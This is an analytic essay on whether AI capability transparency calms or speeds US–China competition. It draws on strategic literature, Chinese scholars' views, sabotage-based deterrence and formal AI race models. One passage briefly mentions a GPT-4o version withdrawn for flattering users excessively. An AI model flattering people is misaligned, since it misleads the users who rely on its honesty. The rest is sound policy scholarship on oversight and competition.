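# Whether capability transparency stabilizes or accelerates US–China AI competition

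## What the question means and what each side can already see

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence, and each government judges the other's progress from partial information. Capability transparency is one state's ability to see how advanced a rival's AI is. Researchers in international security disagree about whether more transparency would calm the competition between the two countries or speed it up. What each government believes about AI matters as much as the technology itself. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think it far from clear that advanced AI could give the United States lasting dominance over other states. But a government that believed this was possible might consider a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

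A state can learn about a rival's AI directly from the rival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stage in which Washington and Beijing would exchange information so that neither mistakes rapid AI progress for a sign of imminent aggression. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported that the two governments agreed in May 2026 to set up an AI dialogue, so a channel may soon exist. A state can also read what developers publish, often for customers or investors and without foreign governments in mind. It can also gather intelligence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists spies, leaks, power-grid analysis and intercepted communications among the ways to find a hidden data centre.

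The effect of information about a rival's capabilities depends partly on how it arrives. A government can choose when to give a private briefing and what to include, but it cannot take back a published paper or limit it to one reader. Intelligence may convince the side that collects it more than a voluntary disclosure would, because the other side did not choose what to show. But it reassures only the side that collects it, because the observed state may never find out what its rival knows.

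### Two kinds of stability

"Calming the competition" can mean improving crisis stability or arms-race stability, which nuclear strategists treat as distinct. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) calls a crisis stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first for fear that the other is about to. He defines arms-race stability as the absence of reasons to enlarge or improve a nuclear force out of that same fear.

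Crisis stability and arms-race stability need slightly wider definitions for AI, because the feared attack might be a cyberattack on a data centre and the build-up might be of computer chips. Crisis stability here means that neither side gains by attacking first during a confrontation. Arms-race stability means that neither side feels driven to speed up or enlarge its programme in response to the other.

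Acton regards the two as one problem on different timescales. A state that feels vulnerable can fire within minutes, raise its alert level within hours, move existing weapons over months, or build new ones over years. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a nuclear first-strike plan the previous summer. Acton thinks this partly explains why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba.

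A single disclosure can improve crisis stability while weakening arms-race stability. Suppose that during a standoff over Taiwan, American officials give their Chinese counterparts convincing test results showing that the best American model cannot locate China's missile submarines. China then has less reason to strike early. But the same results also show that the model writes software far better than any Chinese one, so Beijing orders a crash programme to catch up.

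### What a disclosure can carry

Much of what either side wants to know concerns compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. A training run is the long computation that feeds data through a model and adjusts its numerical parameters, or weights, until it performs well. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported a total of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for its model in 2024 but no longer disclosed the figure a year later.

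Training a leading model takes 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, while running it afterwards takes a single cluster of a few chips, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). Open weights let others skip the training, because anyone can download the trained parameters. For the top open models, these come to about one terabyte, roughly what a portable hard drive holds. Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another way to benefit from someone else's training run at lower cost. Washington and Beijing are now in dispute over the practice.

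A rival can learn three kinds of information. Position information shows how far along the other side is, such as a test score or the size of a training run. Method information shows how the other side got there, which the rival can copy. Vulnerability information shows what the rival could attack, steal or cut off, such as the address of a data centre, the power line that feeds it or the one factory that supplies its chips.

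Disclosures that show how capable an AI programme is usually reveal other information too. A satellite photograph of a data centre indicates the programme's scale, but also gives the site's coordinates. Open weights let a rival measure a model, but also reveal its internal design and save the rival the cost of training it. Even a test score published without further detail gives rivals a small hint about method, because it proves that the result is possible.

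Arguments about transparency often depend on what information the writer expects to be shared. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains separate essays on several sides of the question. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, who favours visible progress, assumes only "moderate" transparency: published evaluations, signs of how much compute a developer is using, and some disclosure about models, while designs and training data can stay secret. This would show each side's position but withhold most of the method, so it is a much smaller request than "openness" suggests.

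A rival cannot always check what it hears. Outsiders can repeat a test on a model they have downloaded, but not on one that has never left the company. Barnett gives the harder case of a state that deletes a dangerous model but may be unable to prove that it kept no copy. Similarly, a state with no secret stock of chips still has to convince its rival that it has none. Inspectors could settle some of these doubts, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warn that inspections of AI could expose proprietary algorithms and military weaknesses. This is the transparency–security trade-off, in which monitoring that proves compliance may also reveal militarily useful secrets.

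### What is visible in late 2026

Public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, are the simplest way to see a rival's position. Developers publish scores when they release a model, often in a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and risks. In 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness and found that companies tended to publish evaluations. But the companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the results, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has already seen the questions will score too high, so a Chinese analyst who reads an American score has reason to discount it but doesn't know by how much.

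System cards can also give foreign readers unintended clues about how hard the firms are racing. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and another of the essayists, observed in 2025 that the cards typically described external testing periods of a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months.

An American agency can learn much more from a downloadable Chinese model. It can run the model on its own machines and test it for anything it likes, including abilities the developer never mentioned, without anyone in China knowing. It cannot tell from the model how the developer made it. Three of the most influential open developers (DeepSeek and Alibaba of China, and Meta of the United States) averaged 30 points out of 100 in the index by Wan and colleagues, below the overall average of about 40. The agency can also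 examine only what the laboratory has chosen to release.

Data centre buildings are also visible. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group estimates the size of AI data centres, mostly from public sources. Its analysts look for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. They count the cooling units and the fans on each, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and use that to estimate how much power the computers draw. They then divide that figure by the power needed per chip, assuming the most likely type, to estimate the number of chips.

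Company filings help correct the estimate. American local governments often publish permit applications online, and air-quality permits list the backup generators and their capacity, sometimes with blueprints and the owner's name. Some companies state the power capacity or chip count in their own reports. For one large OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six separate sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's deployed AI compute, though the true share could be between 30% and 79%.

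Satellite images are best at catching discrepancies between what companies say and what they build. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images with company statements at one site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis, Tennessee, and found that official timelines did not always match the construction. The images cannot show the chips inside. Unlike amateurs, governments can also use spies, intercepts and their own satellites, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that infrared images could help too. A large site is hard to disguise from all of these methods at once because it uses so much power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts.

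### What stays hidden

The models that matter most in a race are the ones a developer has not released. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warned in 2025 that the leading American laboratories were moving towards closed development. This would keep their most advanced capabilities out of public view and make it harder for other governments, including allies, to tell how close the laboratories were to human-level AI. A rival that tracks only public releases sees capabilities that lag behind the developer's best models by an unknown amount.

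Companies guard their training methods nearly as closely. Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about training data, training compute and how people use their models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reported that ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, disclosed nothing about energy use. An analyst could otherwise use electricity figures to estimate compute.

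Secrecy about methods also makes estimates of who is ahead unreliable. Barnett cites studies in which better techniques cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a laboratory whose techniques are a year ahead could get as much from its chips as a rival could from 3 to 60 times as many. Even an exact count of the rival's chips would leave most of that range unresolved.

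Military use is even harder to see. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, argue that the most consequential uses of AI in diplomacy, intelligence and defence are the least visible, because governments want to conceal them and the companies that supply the systems have commercial and contractual reasons not to disclose them. AI companies' civilian and military customers also overlap more than they used to. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications and reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. Vaynman and Volpe expect commercial breakthroughs to stay fairly public, but say states could use this visible commercial activity to hide military work.

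Neither side knows the other's true stock of chips. Barnett notes that smuggled chips leave no formal records and that states may refuse to count chips in military data centres. Epoch AI's searches often miss sites below about 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant amount of compute. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many small clusters, which makes inspections less useful. Monitoring the public grid could miss large sites too, because reactors like those on some aircraft carriers could power 100,000 H100s without using it. These gaps are limited for now because, by Barnett's account, most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres.

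### Where the two countries differ

Public sources show far more of American infrastructure than of Chinese infrastructure. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of Epoch AI's data, includes 86 sites, three of them in China, and attributes the imbalance to what open sources can verify, not to where the construction is. One reason is that countries vary greatly in whether they publish local permits. Another is that Chinese data centres often enclose their substations in a building, which hides a feature analysts look for.

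China announces a national total for computing capacity. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives it as 788 exaFLOP per second in June 2025, about what 800,000 H100s could deliver on paper. Tao also cites outside estimates that put the American lead at fivefold to tenfold. A rival cannot learn from the national total where the chips are or what they are running.

The United States is more open than China about its buildings, but China is more open with its models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private, so Chinese testers can query those models but can't examine their internals. American testers can download the full weights of China's best-known models.

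In both countries, companies hold most of the information, and a government may know less about its own national position than a few engineers do. Foreign observers do not always take this into account. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. An American company can therefore send the Chinese government a strategic message by launching a product, even if no US official approved the launch or noticed it. Kreps makes the related point that companies' timelines and incentives can differ from those of governments, which can weaken the signals that states try to send each other.

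### The two claims

Those who expect transparency to stabilize the competition argue that fear of surprise causes much of the harm. A government that can see how advanced its rival's AI is has less reason to strike early, or to race to close a lead that may not exist.

Those who expect capability transparency to accelerate the competition argue that evidence of a rival's progress gives a government a reason to catch up. The evidence may also show that government what to copy and where to attack.

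## The strategic arguments for and against visibility

Sarah Kreps makes the fullest case for letting rivals see each other's AI progress in her essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can reason, learn and plan across many fields, and she thinks the most dangerous time is the long stretch before it arrives. During that period, governments know that something important is coming, but they don't know how close a rival is, what it intends or what it would refuse to tolerate. The longer this uncertainty lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge each other.

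### The security dilemma

Kreps starts from the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in a 1978 article. One state builds up its forces to feel safer. Its neighbour cannot tell whether they are for defence or attack, so it assumes they are for attack and builds up its own. The first state then feels less safe than before and builds more. Even if both want only to be left alone, each comes to fear that it will face a stronger enemy if it waits, and attacking early begins to look sensible.

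Kreps thinks AI makes this worse because much of its progress happens in datasets, private code and computing clusters, which analysts can't count the way they count missiles. If governments could follow published test results and the scale of training, they could adjust their expectations step by step instead of guessing. Kreps also wants development to go faster, which would shorten the uncertain period. She expects AGI itself to help by forecasting how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

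She draws her historical evidence from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Cuba is an awkward example, because in Acton's account Khrushchev sent the missiles partly because of something he had learned about American planning. Her argument would weaken further if rivals who could see each other clearly had just as many crises.

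The indicators Kreps proposes also don't fully address the problem Jervis described. A test score shows how well a model finds software flaws, but not whether its owner will use it to repair its own networks or to break into someone else's. Information about a rival's position can still leave a government guessing about what that rival wants.

Kreps admits that openness is a prisoner's dilemma. A side that opens up alone may lose ground, so each does better by staying closed whatever the other does, although both would be safer if both were open. She proposes small, verifiable steps, such as tracking compute, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use, so that neither side risks much if the other cheats. She suspects that China has more reason than a democracy to hide. That fits China's secrecy about its data centres but not its open release of models. If this one-sided openness has done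 China little harm, the dilemma is milder than Kreps supposes.

### Whether a faster race would help

Miles Brundage, in the same collection, also wants governments to see more of each other's AI. He proposes audits, reciprocal visits to research sites and advance notice of major model releases. He disagrees with Kreps about speed, arguing that companies and states skimp on safety and security in a fast race. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a written policy in 2025 allowing them to relax their safeguards if others did. Under policies like these, seeing competitors relax their safeguards can directly lead a company to lower its own standards.

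Brundage also cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out skilled state hackers. The same companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. Faster development would therefore give hackers more to steal before the companies could protect it.

He accepts that companies test for less time partly because they have become better at testing, but notes that flaws they knew about, or could easily have found, kept reaching users. OpenAI, for instance, had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered people excessively. If fewer such flaws reached users as competition intensified, that would count against his argument.

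The disagreement over speed depends heavily on how soon AGI arrives. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that many now expect AGI within a decade. If they are right, little of the ambiguous period is left to shorten, and the case for speeding up is much weaker. The case for shared indicators becomes more urgent but harder to act on. Governments would have only a few years to agree on what to measure, and Brundage thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, so a quarterly report might be out of date when it arrived.

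### When the fear is justified

Accurate information calms a government whose fears are exaggerated, but it may alarm one whose fears are correct. Political scientists distinguish two reasons why states fight wars that leave both worse off. In an information problem, the states misjudge each other's strength or intentions and would settle if they knew the truth. In a commitment problem, one state is about to become much stronger and cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. Patell and Guest apply this distinction to AI, drawing on James Fearon and Robert Powell. Powell showed that a large enough shift in power can lead to war even when both sides have complete information.

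An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. They are evenly matched today, so the laggard in AI can expect 50 from a peaceful split and 40 from fighting (half of 100, minus 10). If the leader acquires powerful AI, the laggard's chance of winning a war drops to one in ten. Fighting would then bring the laggard nothing (10 minus 10), so the leader need not offer it anything. A laggard that is certain of this does better by attacking now and getting 40 than by waiting and getting 0. The leader would gladly promise it 45 to avoid the war, but both states know that the leader would have no reason to keep that promise once it was strong.

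Now suppose the laggard is unsure whether the shift will happen. Waiting is worth 50 if it doesn't and 0 if it does, so waiting is better than attacking if the laggard thinks the chance of a shift is below 20%. A laggard that thinks the chance is 50% will attack unless it sees convincing evidence that no shift is coming. If it thinks the chance is 10%, it will wait, but convincing evidence that the shift is coming would make it attack. The effect of a disclosure therefore depends on what is true and on what the rival already believes.

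There is little evidence on where governments stand today. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it. They think this complacency may reduce the risk of preventive war, and they find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they consider an attack more likely if it became evident that the other side's AI was rapidly improving itself, in which case a clearer view of the rival would be dangerous.

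Fearon himself doubts that AI will shift power this much. In his essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state with AGI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. The defender could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, choose its moves at random, or smuggle in warheads if missile defences became too good. The attacker could never test a disarming strike at full scale. If Fearon is right, the commitment problem largely disappears and the main danger is mistaken fear, which information could correct. Information about nuclear forces would then be the most useful, since proof that submarines can still hide would reassure a government more than an AI test score. Repeated success in tracking an opponent's submarines and mobile missile launchers would be strong evidence against his argument.

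### Why promises are hard to believe

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made that easy. They identify two obstacles. The power-shift problem is that a country's behavior today is weak evidence of what it would do with far more power. Penalties that look large now might also seem trivial to a country that AI had made enormously rich. The type-shift problem is that intentions change, because new leaders take office and existing ones may become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach.

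Patell and Guest's formal model has three steps. A leading state, which alone knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, sends a signal. Its rival then decides whether to launch a preventive attack. If the rival holds back, the leader gains an overwhelming advantage and chooses whether to use it. Spending money up front to show good faith doesn't help the rival tell the two types apart, because an aggressive leader would also pay in order to buy time. A public promise can work, but only if *V* ≤ *m*, where *V* is what an aggressive leader would gain from domination and *m* is what it would lose by breaking its word. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation could outweigh a gain that large.

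Greater openness about current capabilities or thinking in Washington would not solve this. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a world in which rivals remain uncertain. A rival may doubt that AI can deliver lasting dominance, that the United States is on course to achieve it, or that Washington would use it to crush others. While those doubts last, fairly modest assurances may be enough to prevent an attack. A disclosure that proved the United States was on course would remove one of those doubts, and stronger assurances would be needed.

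Some of Patell and Guest's own proposals raise the same difficulty. The Pentagon keeps its most sensitive weapons work in Special Access Programs and can limit what Congress learns about them. Patell and Guest suggest that fuller oversight of any AI-derived weapons in these programs would signal restraint. They acknowledge that it could also reveal to rivals that such weapons were coming, and so speed up the competition or even provoke an attack. They think the benefits probably outweigh the risk, because a rival would have only weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

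Their strongest form of reassurance would need much more transparency than Kreps has in mind. The United States could try to guarantee that its AI systems were unable or unwilling to help attack another country's sovereignty. Rivals would then want proof that the United States had no secret systems without this limit, which might mean tracking much of the compute in the country. The type-shift problem also makes regular contact more useful than a single disclosure, because it lets a rival check whether intentions have changed.

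Patell and Guest would have been too pessimistic if a promise reassured a government that expected to fall far behind. They cite one survey experiment by Takei, who concluded that the consequences of going back on a public assurance can make it credible. But survey answers are weak evidence of what leaders would do if they thought their country's survival was at stake.

### Openness and exposure to attack

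Karl Mueller, another essayist in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that sharing technology and being transparent about its development may make rivals less suspicious while leaving them better able to attack. He writes that a state can prevent an attack on an AI programme by making the attack unlikely to succeed, threatening to retaliate, or making peace more attractive. Openness can make peace more attractive, but it undermines defences that rely on concealment and deception.

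He also doubts that openness builds much trust quickly. Reputations change slowly, and foreign audiences can nearly always find words or actions that fit their existing suspicions. He thinks reassurance may be more promising with other countries than between Washington and Beijing, at least in the near term.

The danger a disclosure adds depends on what the rival already knows. Satellites can locate a large data centre, so publishing its address adds little, but revealing that it depends on a single supplier could help an attacker much more. Mueller thinks the size and variety of the American AI sector make it hard to cripple, which suggests that a country with fewer large sites has more to lose from listing them. If investigations of real sabotage found that the attackers had relied on espionage rather than the victim's disclosures, his trade-off would look less severe.

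A lagging state may not want to attack anyway. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then put the technology to better use. A government with that plan would have little reason to destroy American laboratories and good reason to spy on them. Method information would be the most valuable thing openness could reveal to it.

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that relies on AI projects being vulnerable to attack. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. Capable states would threaten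 to sabotage any project that endangered their survival, by means ranging from covert interference with a training run to physical destruction. Knowing this, neither side would try to race ahead. Unlike a promise, the threat is meant to work even if neither side trusts the other.

This kind of deterrence requires each state to see the other's projects well enough to know when to issue a threat, and to have enough access to sabotage them. Such visibility and access could improve arms-race stability, because a sprint for the lead would invite sabotage. They could also harm crisis stability, because in a confrontation, such as one over Taiwan, each side would know where the other's AI programme was vulnerable and might gain by striking first.

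The projects may also be too hard to see for the plan to work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that Hendrycks and his co-authors underestimate this difficulty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* adds that their paper never precisely defined which projects would cross the line. Hendrycks later gave the example of automated AI research, which happens inside a company's software and would not show up in a satellite photograph of the building. A state might miss such a project and so fail to deter it, or mistake an ordinary project for one and attack it needlessly.

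The proposal predicts that states will naturally deter each other, and events can test this. Rendall and colleagues think AI has arguably already begun to speed up its own development, given how much of the engineering coding agents now do. If this continued in plain view and neither government threatened to interfere, the prediction would look wrong.

### The case for keeping some uncertainty

The technologist Eric Drexler takes nearly the opposite view from Kreps, arguing in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that uncertainty restrains both sides because no government can be confident of winning. New algorithms keep changing how much compute a given capability requires. Systems that work in controlled conditions often fail against a real opponent. Neither side knows how much the other has already stolen or broken into. Drexler's example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking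 operation that went undetected inside critical American infrastructure for years.

Drexler argues that the danger comes when it becomes clear who will win. The side that expects to lose may see a threat to its existence and take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones. This is the commitment problem again, with uncertainty about the outcome keeping the laggard from attacking. Drexler still wants governments to verify agreed facts about what weapon systems can and cannot do while keeping sensitive details secret, a combination he calls structured transparency and constrained opacity.

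Uncertainty can also encourage war. Rendall and colleagues point out that assessments of AI capabilities are often wrong. Two governments could each conclude from the same unclear evidence that it would win, and a war that began this way would count against Drexler's argument. His argument also has an internal tension. If the uncertainties are as deep and lasting as he says, ordinary disclosures are unlikely to remove them, and governments have less reason to protect that uncertainty.

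Kreps and Drexler may both be right, because they have different kinds of uncertainty in mind. Leaders are more cautious about starting a war when they don't know who would win, but they may start one by mistake when they don't know what a rival is doing at a particular moment, such as whether a power failure was an accident or a cyberattack.

### What Chinese scholars argue

Several Chinese scholars are more concerned with these sudden misunderstandings than with long-term visibility. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains five essays published by a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The centre also does research for Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry. The essays are not official policy, but they probably stay within limits that officials accept.

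Qi Haotian of Peking University argues that the competition in military AI is worse than a security dilemma. In a pure security dilemma, both sides would be content with the status quo, but he thinks China and the United States each want to use AI to change it in their own favour. If so, some of each side's fears are justified, and better information cannot remove them. Qi still thinks "limited two-way transparency" could help prevent serious misjudgments, perhaps through some sharing of testing practices and safety information about algorithms. He doubts that recognising common risks will be enough to stop the escalation.

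Qi also gives a reason why the weaker side might not welcome a clear view of the stronger side's capabilities. A state that doubts its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike may feel pressure to use them before they are destroyed. A convincing demonstration that American AI could find Chinese missiles would add to that pressure. Sun Chenghao, writing in the same volume, expects mutual transparency about nuclear and other strategic capabilities to remain difficult in the near term, and recommends starting with less sensitive subjects.

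Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, worries that governments will mistake AI failures for hostile acts. Kreps hopes that transparency will calm the race, but this worry leads Xiao to argue, in *Beyond the AI Race*, that the language of a race makes transparency politically difficult. She would therefore manage shared risks separately from the competition over capabilities. However, Chinese companies have kept releasing open weights while talk of a race has grown louder, which counts against her account. If commercial incentives matter more than political language, changing the language will achieve little.

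In another essay in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University argues that the United States concentrates on building the most capable models, while China concentrates on spreading AI through its economy. This raises the question of whether Kreps's indicators would measure the right thing, since benchmark scores and the size of training runs would describe American progress better than Chinese progress. American officials might think China was behind in the same race when it was pursuing a different goal. Rendall and colleagues likewise find that China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, though they warn that it might start to if it came to believe there was a race. A large Chinese state programme devoted to frontier models at the expense of applications would be evidence against Lu's argument.

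None of the five essays proposes that either country disclose how much compute it has or what its most advanced models can do.

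## What formal models of a race predict

Strategic argument alone can't settle whether a disclosure's benefits outweigh its dangers. Formal models require assumptions precise enough to calculate an answer. The best-known models describe a race to build a powerful and dangerous technology, in which a competitor can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. They calculate the chance that the technology causes a disaster, not the speed of the race or the chance of war. A disclosure could make AI arrive sooner without making a disaster more likely, or the reverse.

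### A race between capability and caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the simplest model of a race. Several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions reduce performance, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

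The size of µ determines how much a team can gain by skipping precautions. If µ is 10, dropping every precaution adds one point to the score, which rarely closes the gap between two teams. If µ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions beats any team that takes all of them, however talented the safer team is.

A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors find the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own, under each of three assumptions about what the teams know.

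**When no team knows any capability, even its own,** all *n* teams choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases that the team would have won anyway. Teams therefore choose the safety level at which the gain equals the loss, *s* = µ/(*en*), or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 2, both choose full safety and the disaster risk is zero.

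**Each team knows only its own capability, *x*.** A strong team expects to win even if it takes precautions, while a weak one has little chance unless it skimps on safety. The equilibrium is *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a ceiling of 1. In the two-team example, *s* = *x*/2. A rival uses half of any extra capability on safety, so each extra point of capability raises its score by only half a point. By cutting safety by ε, a team can therefore overtake rivals up to 2ε more capable than itself, and the chance that its rival falls in that band is ε. The expected gain is ε × *s*. The expected loss is ε × *x*/2, because *x*/2 is the chance that the team would have won anyway. The two are equal when *s* = *x*/2.

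Averaging 1 − *s* over all possible winners gives a disaster risk of 1/3. When µ is no larger than *en* − *e* + 1, the general formula is 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)). The 2013 report prints µⁿ in place of *n*µ, which doesn't match its own integral, though the two expressions happen to be equal in this example.

**Everyone knows every capability.** Only the gap Δ between the top two teams now matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must reduce its own safety to *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth *s* − Δ to it, while staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking pays only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can stay ahead with a safety level of up to Δ/*e*. When *e* = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to the maximum of 1, and the disaster risk averaged over all possible gaps is 5/12, or about 42%.

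### Why publicity helps some pairs of rivals and harms others

The averages combine two opposite effects. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8. If each knows only its own capability, the leader assumes it is probably well ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.95, which leaves a 5% risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the leader knows it is ahead by only 0.1 and cuts its safety level to 0.1, which raises the risk to 90%.

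If two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.1 and neither knows the other's, the stronger team worries that its rival might be more capable, so it chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40% risk. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team can see that its lead is too big for the rival to close, so it takes every precaution and the risk falls to zero.

In this example, publicity raises the risk whenever the weaker team has more than half the capability of the stronger one, which happens in exactly half of all random pairings. Publicity is worse on average because the increases in risk are larger than the reductions. The difference grows as capability becomes more important. With µ = 10 instead of 2, the risk is about 1% when capabilities are private and 10% when they are public. In the private case, a winner is dangerous only if its capability is low, which requires both teams to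 be weak, while in the public case the teams only have to be close in capability.

Enmity and the number of teams also change the risk. The table shows results from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with µ = 2.

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
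| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Halving enmity reduces the risk by more than secrecy does. The risk is 23% for two teams with enmity of 0.5 that know each other's capabilities, compared with 33% for two teams with enmity of 1 that don't. If openness lowered enmity from 1 to about 0.76, the risk would also be 33%. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore recommend building trust and sharing discoveries, and they acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust. But the model treats enmity as fixed, so it cannot show whether openness would reduce it.

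When enmity is moderate and corner-cutting counts for more than capability, transparency can even be safer. At µ = 0.4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 82% when capabilities are private and 73% when they are public, though both figures are too high for the difference to be reassuring.

A government could not bring about the zero in the first column, because it requires teams to be ignorant of their own ability. In 2013, Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the real situation, since researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. A laboratory that can predict how well its next model will perform is no longer that ignorant, so the realistic choice is between the second and third columns.

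### What changes when luck matters

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. They keep the trade-off between safety and performance, limit the race to two states, and write enmity as η (eta). State *i*'s chance of winning is now

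*e*^(*mk*ᵢ) / (*e*^(*mk*ᵢ) + *e*^(*mk*ⱼ))

where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, and *e* here is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. The number *m* is decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead in performance turns into victory. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time at *m* = 1, 65% at *m* = 6 and 88% at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns back into the 2013 one.

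States gain less from recklessness when luck plays a larger role in the outcome. When two states know they are exactly level, each chooses safety *s* = 2/(*m*η) in equilibrium, capped at 1. If η = 0.9, both states stay completely safe until *m* passes about 2.2. The risk of disaster then rises to 63% at *m* = 6 and 89% at *m* = 20.

Luck weakens both effects of publicity, as the same two pairs of rivals show. With capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8, full enmity and *m* = 6, the disaster risk under public knowledge falls from 90% without luck to about 66% with it. With capabilities of 1.2 and 0.1, luck raises the risk from zero to about 12%, because the laggard now wins roughly one race in seven and takes few precautions.

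Across all possible pairings, luck can reverse the 2013 result. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public information is riskier than private information when *m* is above about 6 and safer when it is below. As decisiveness falls, rivals who know they are close see that cutting corners would gain them little and quickly raise their safety. States that don't know where they stand adjust more slowly, because a weak one may still believe that cutting corners is its best hope of winning. At very low decisiveness, no state takes any risk and the information makes no difference.

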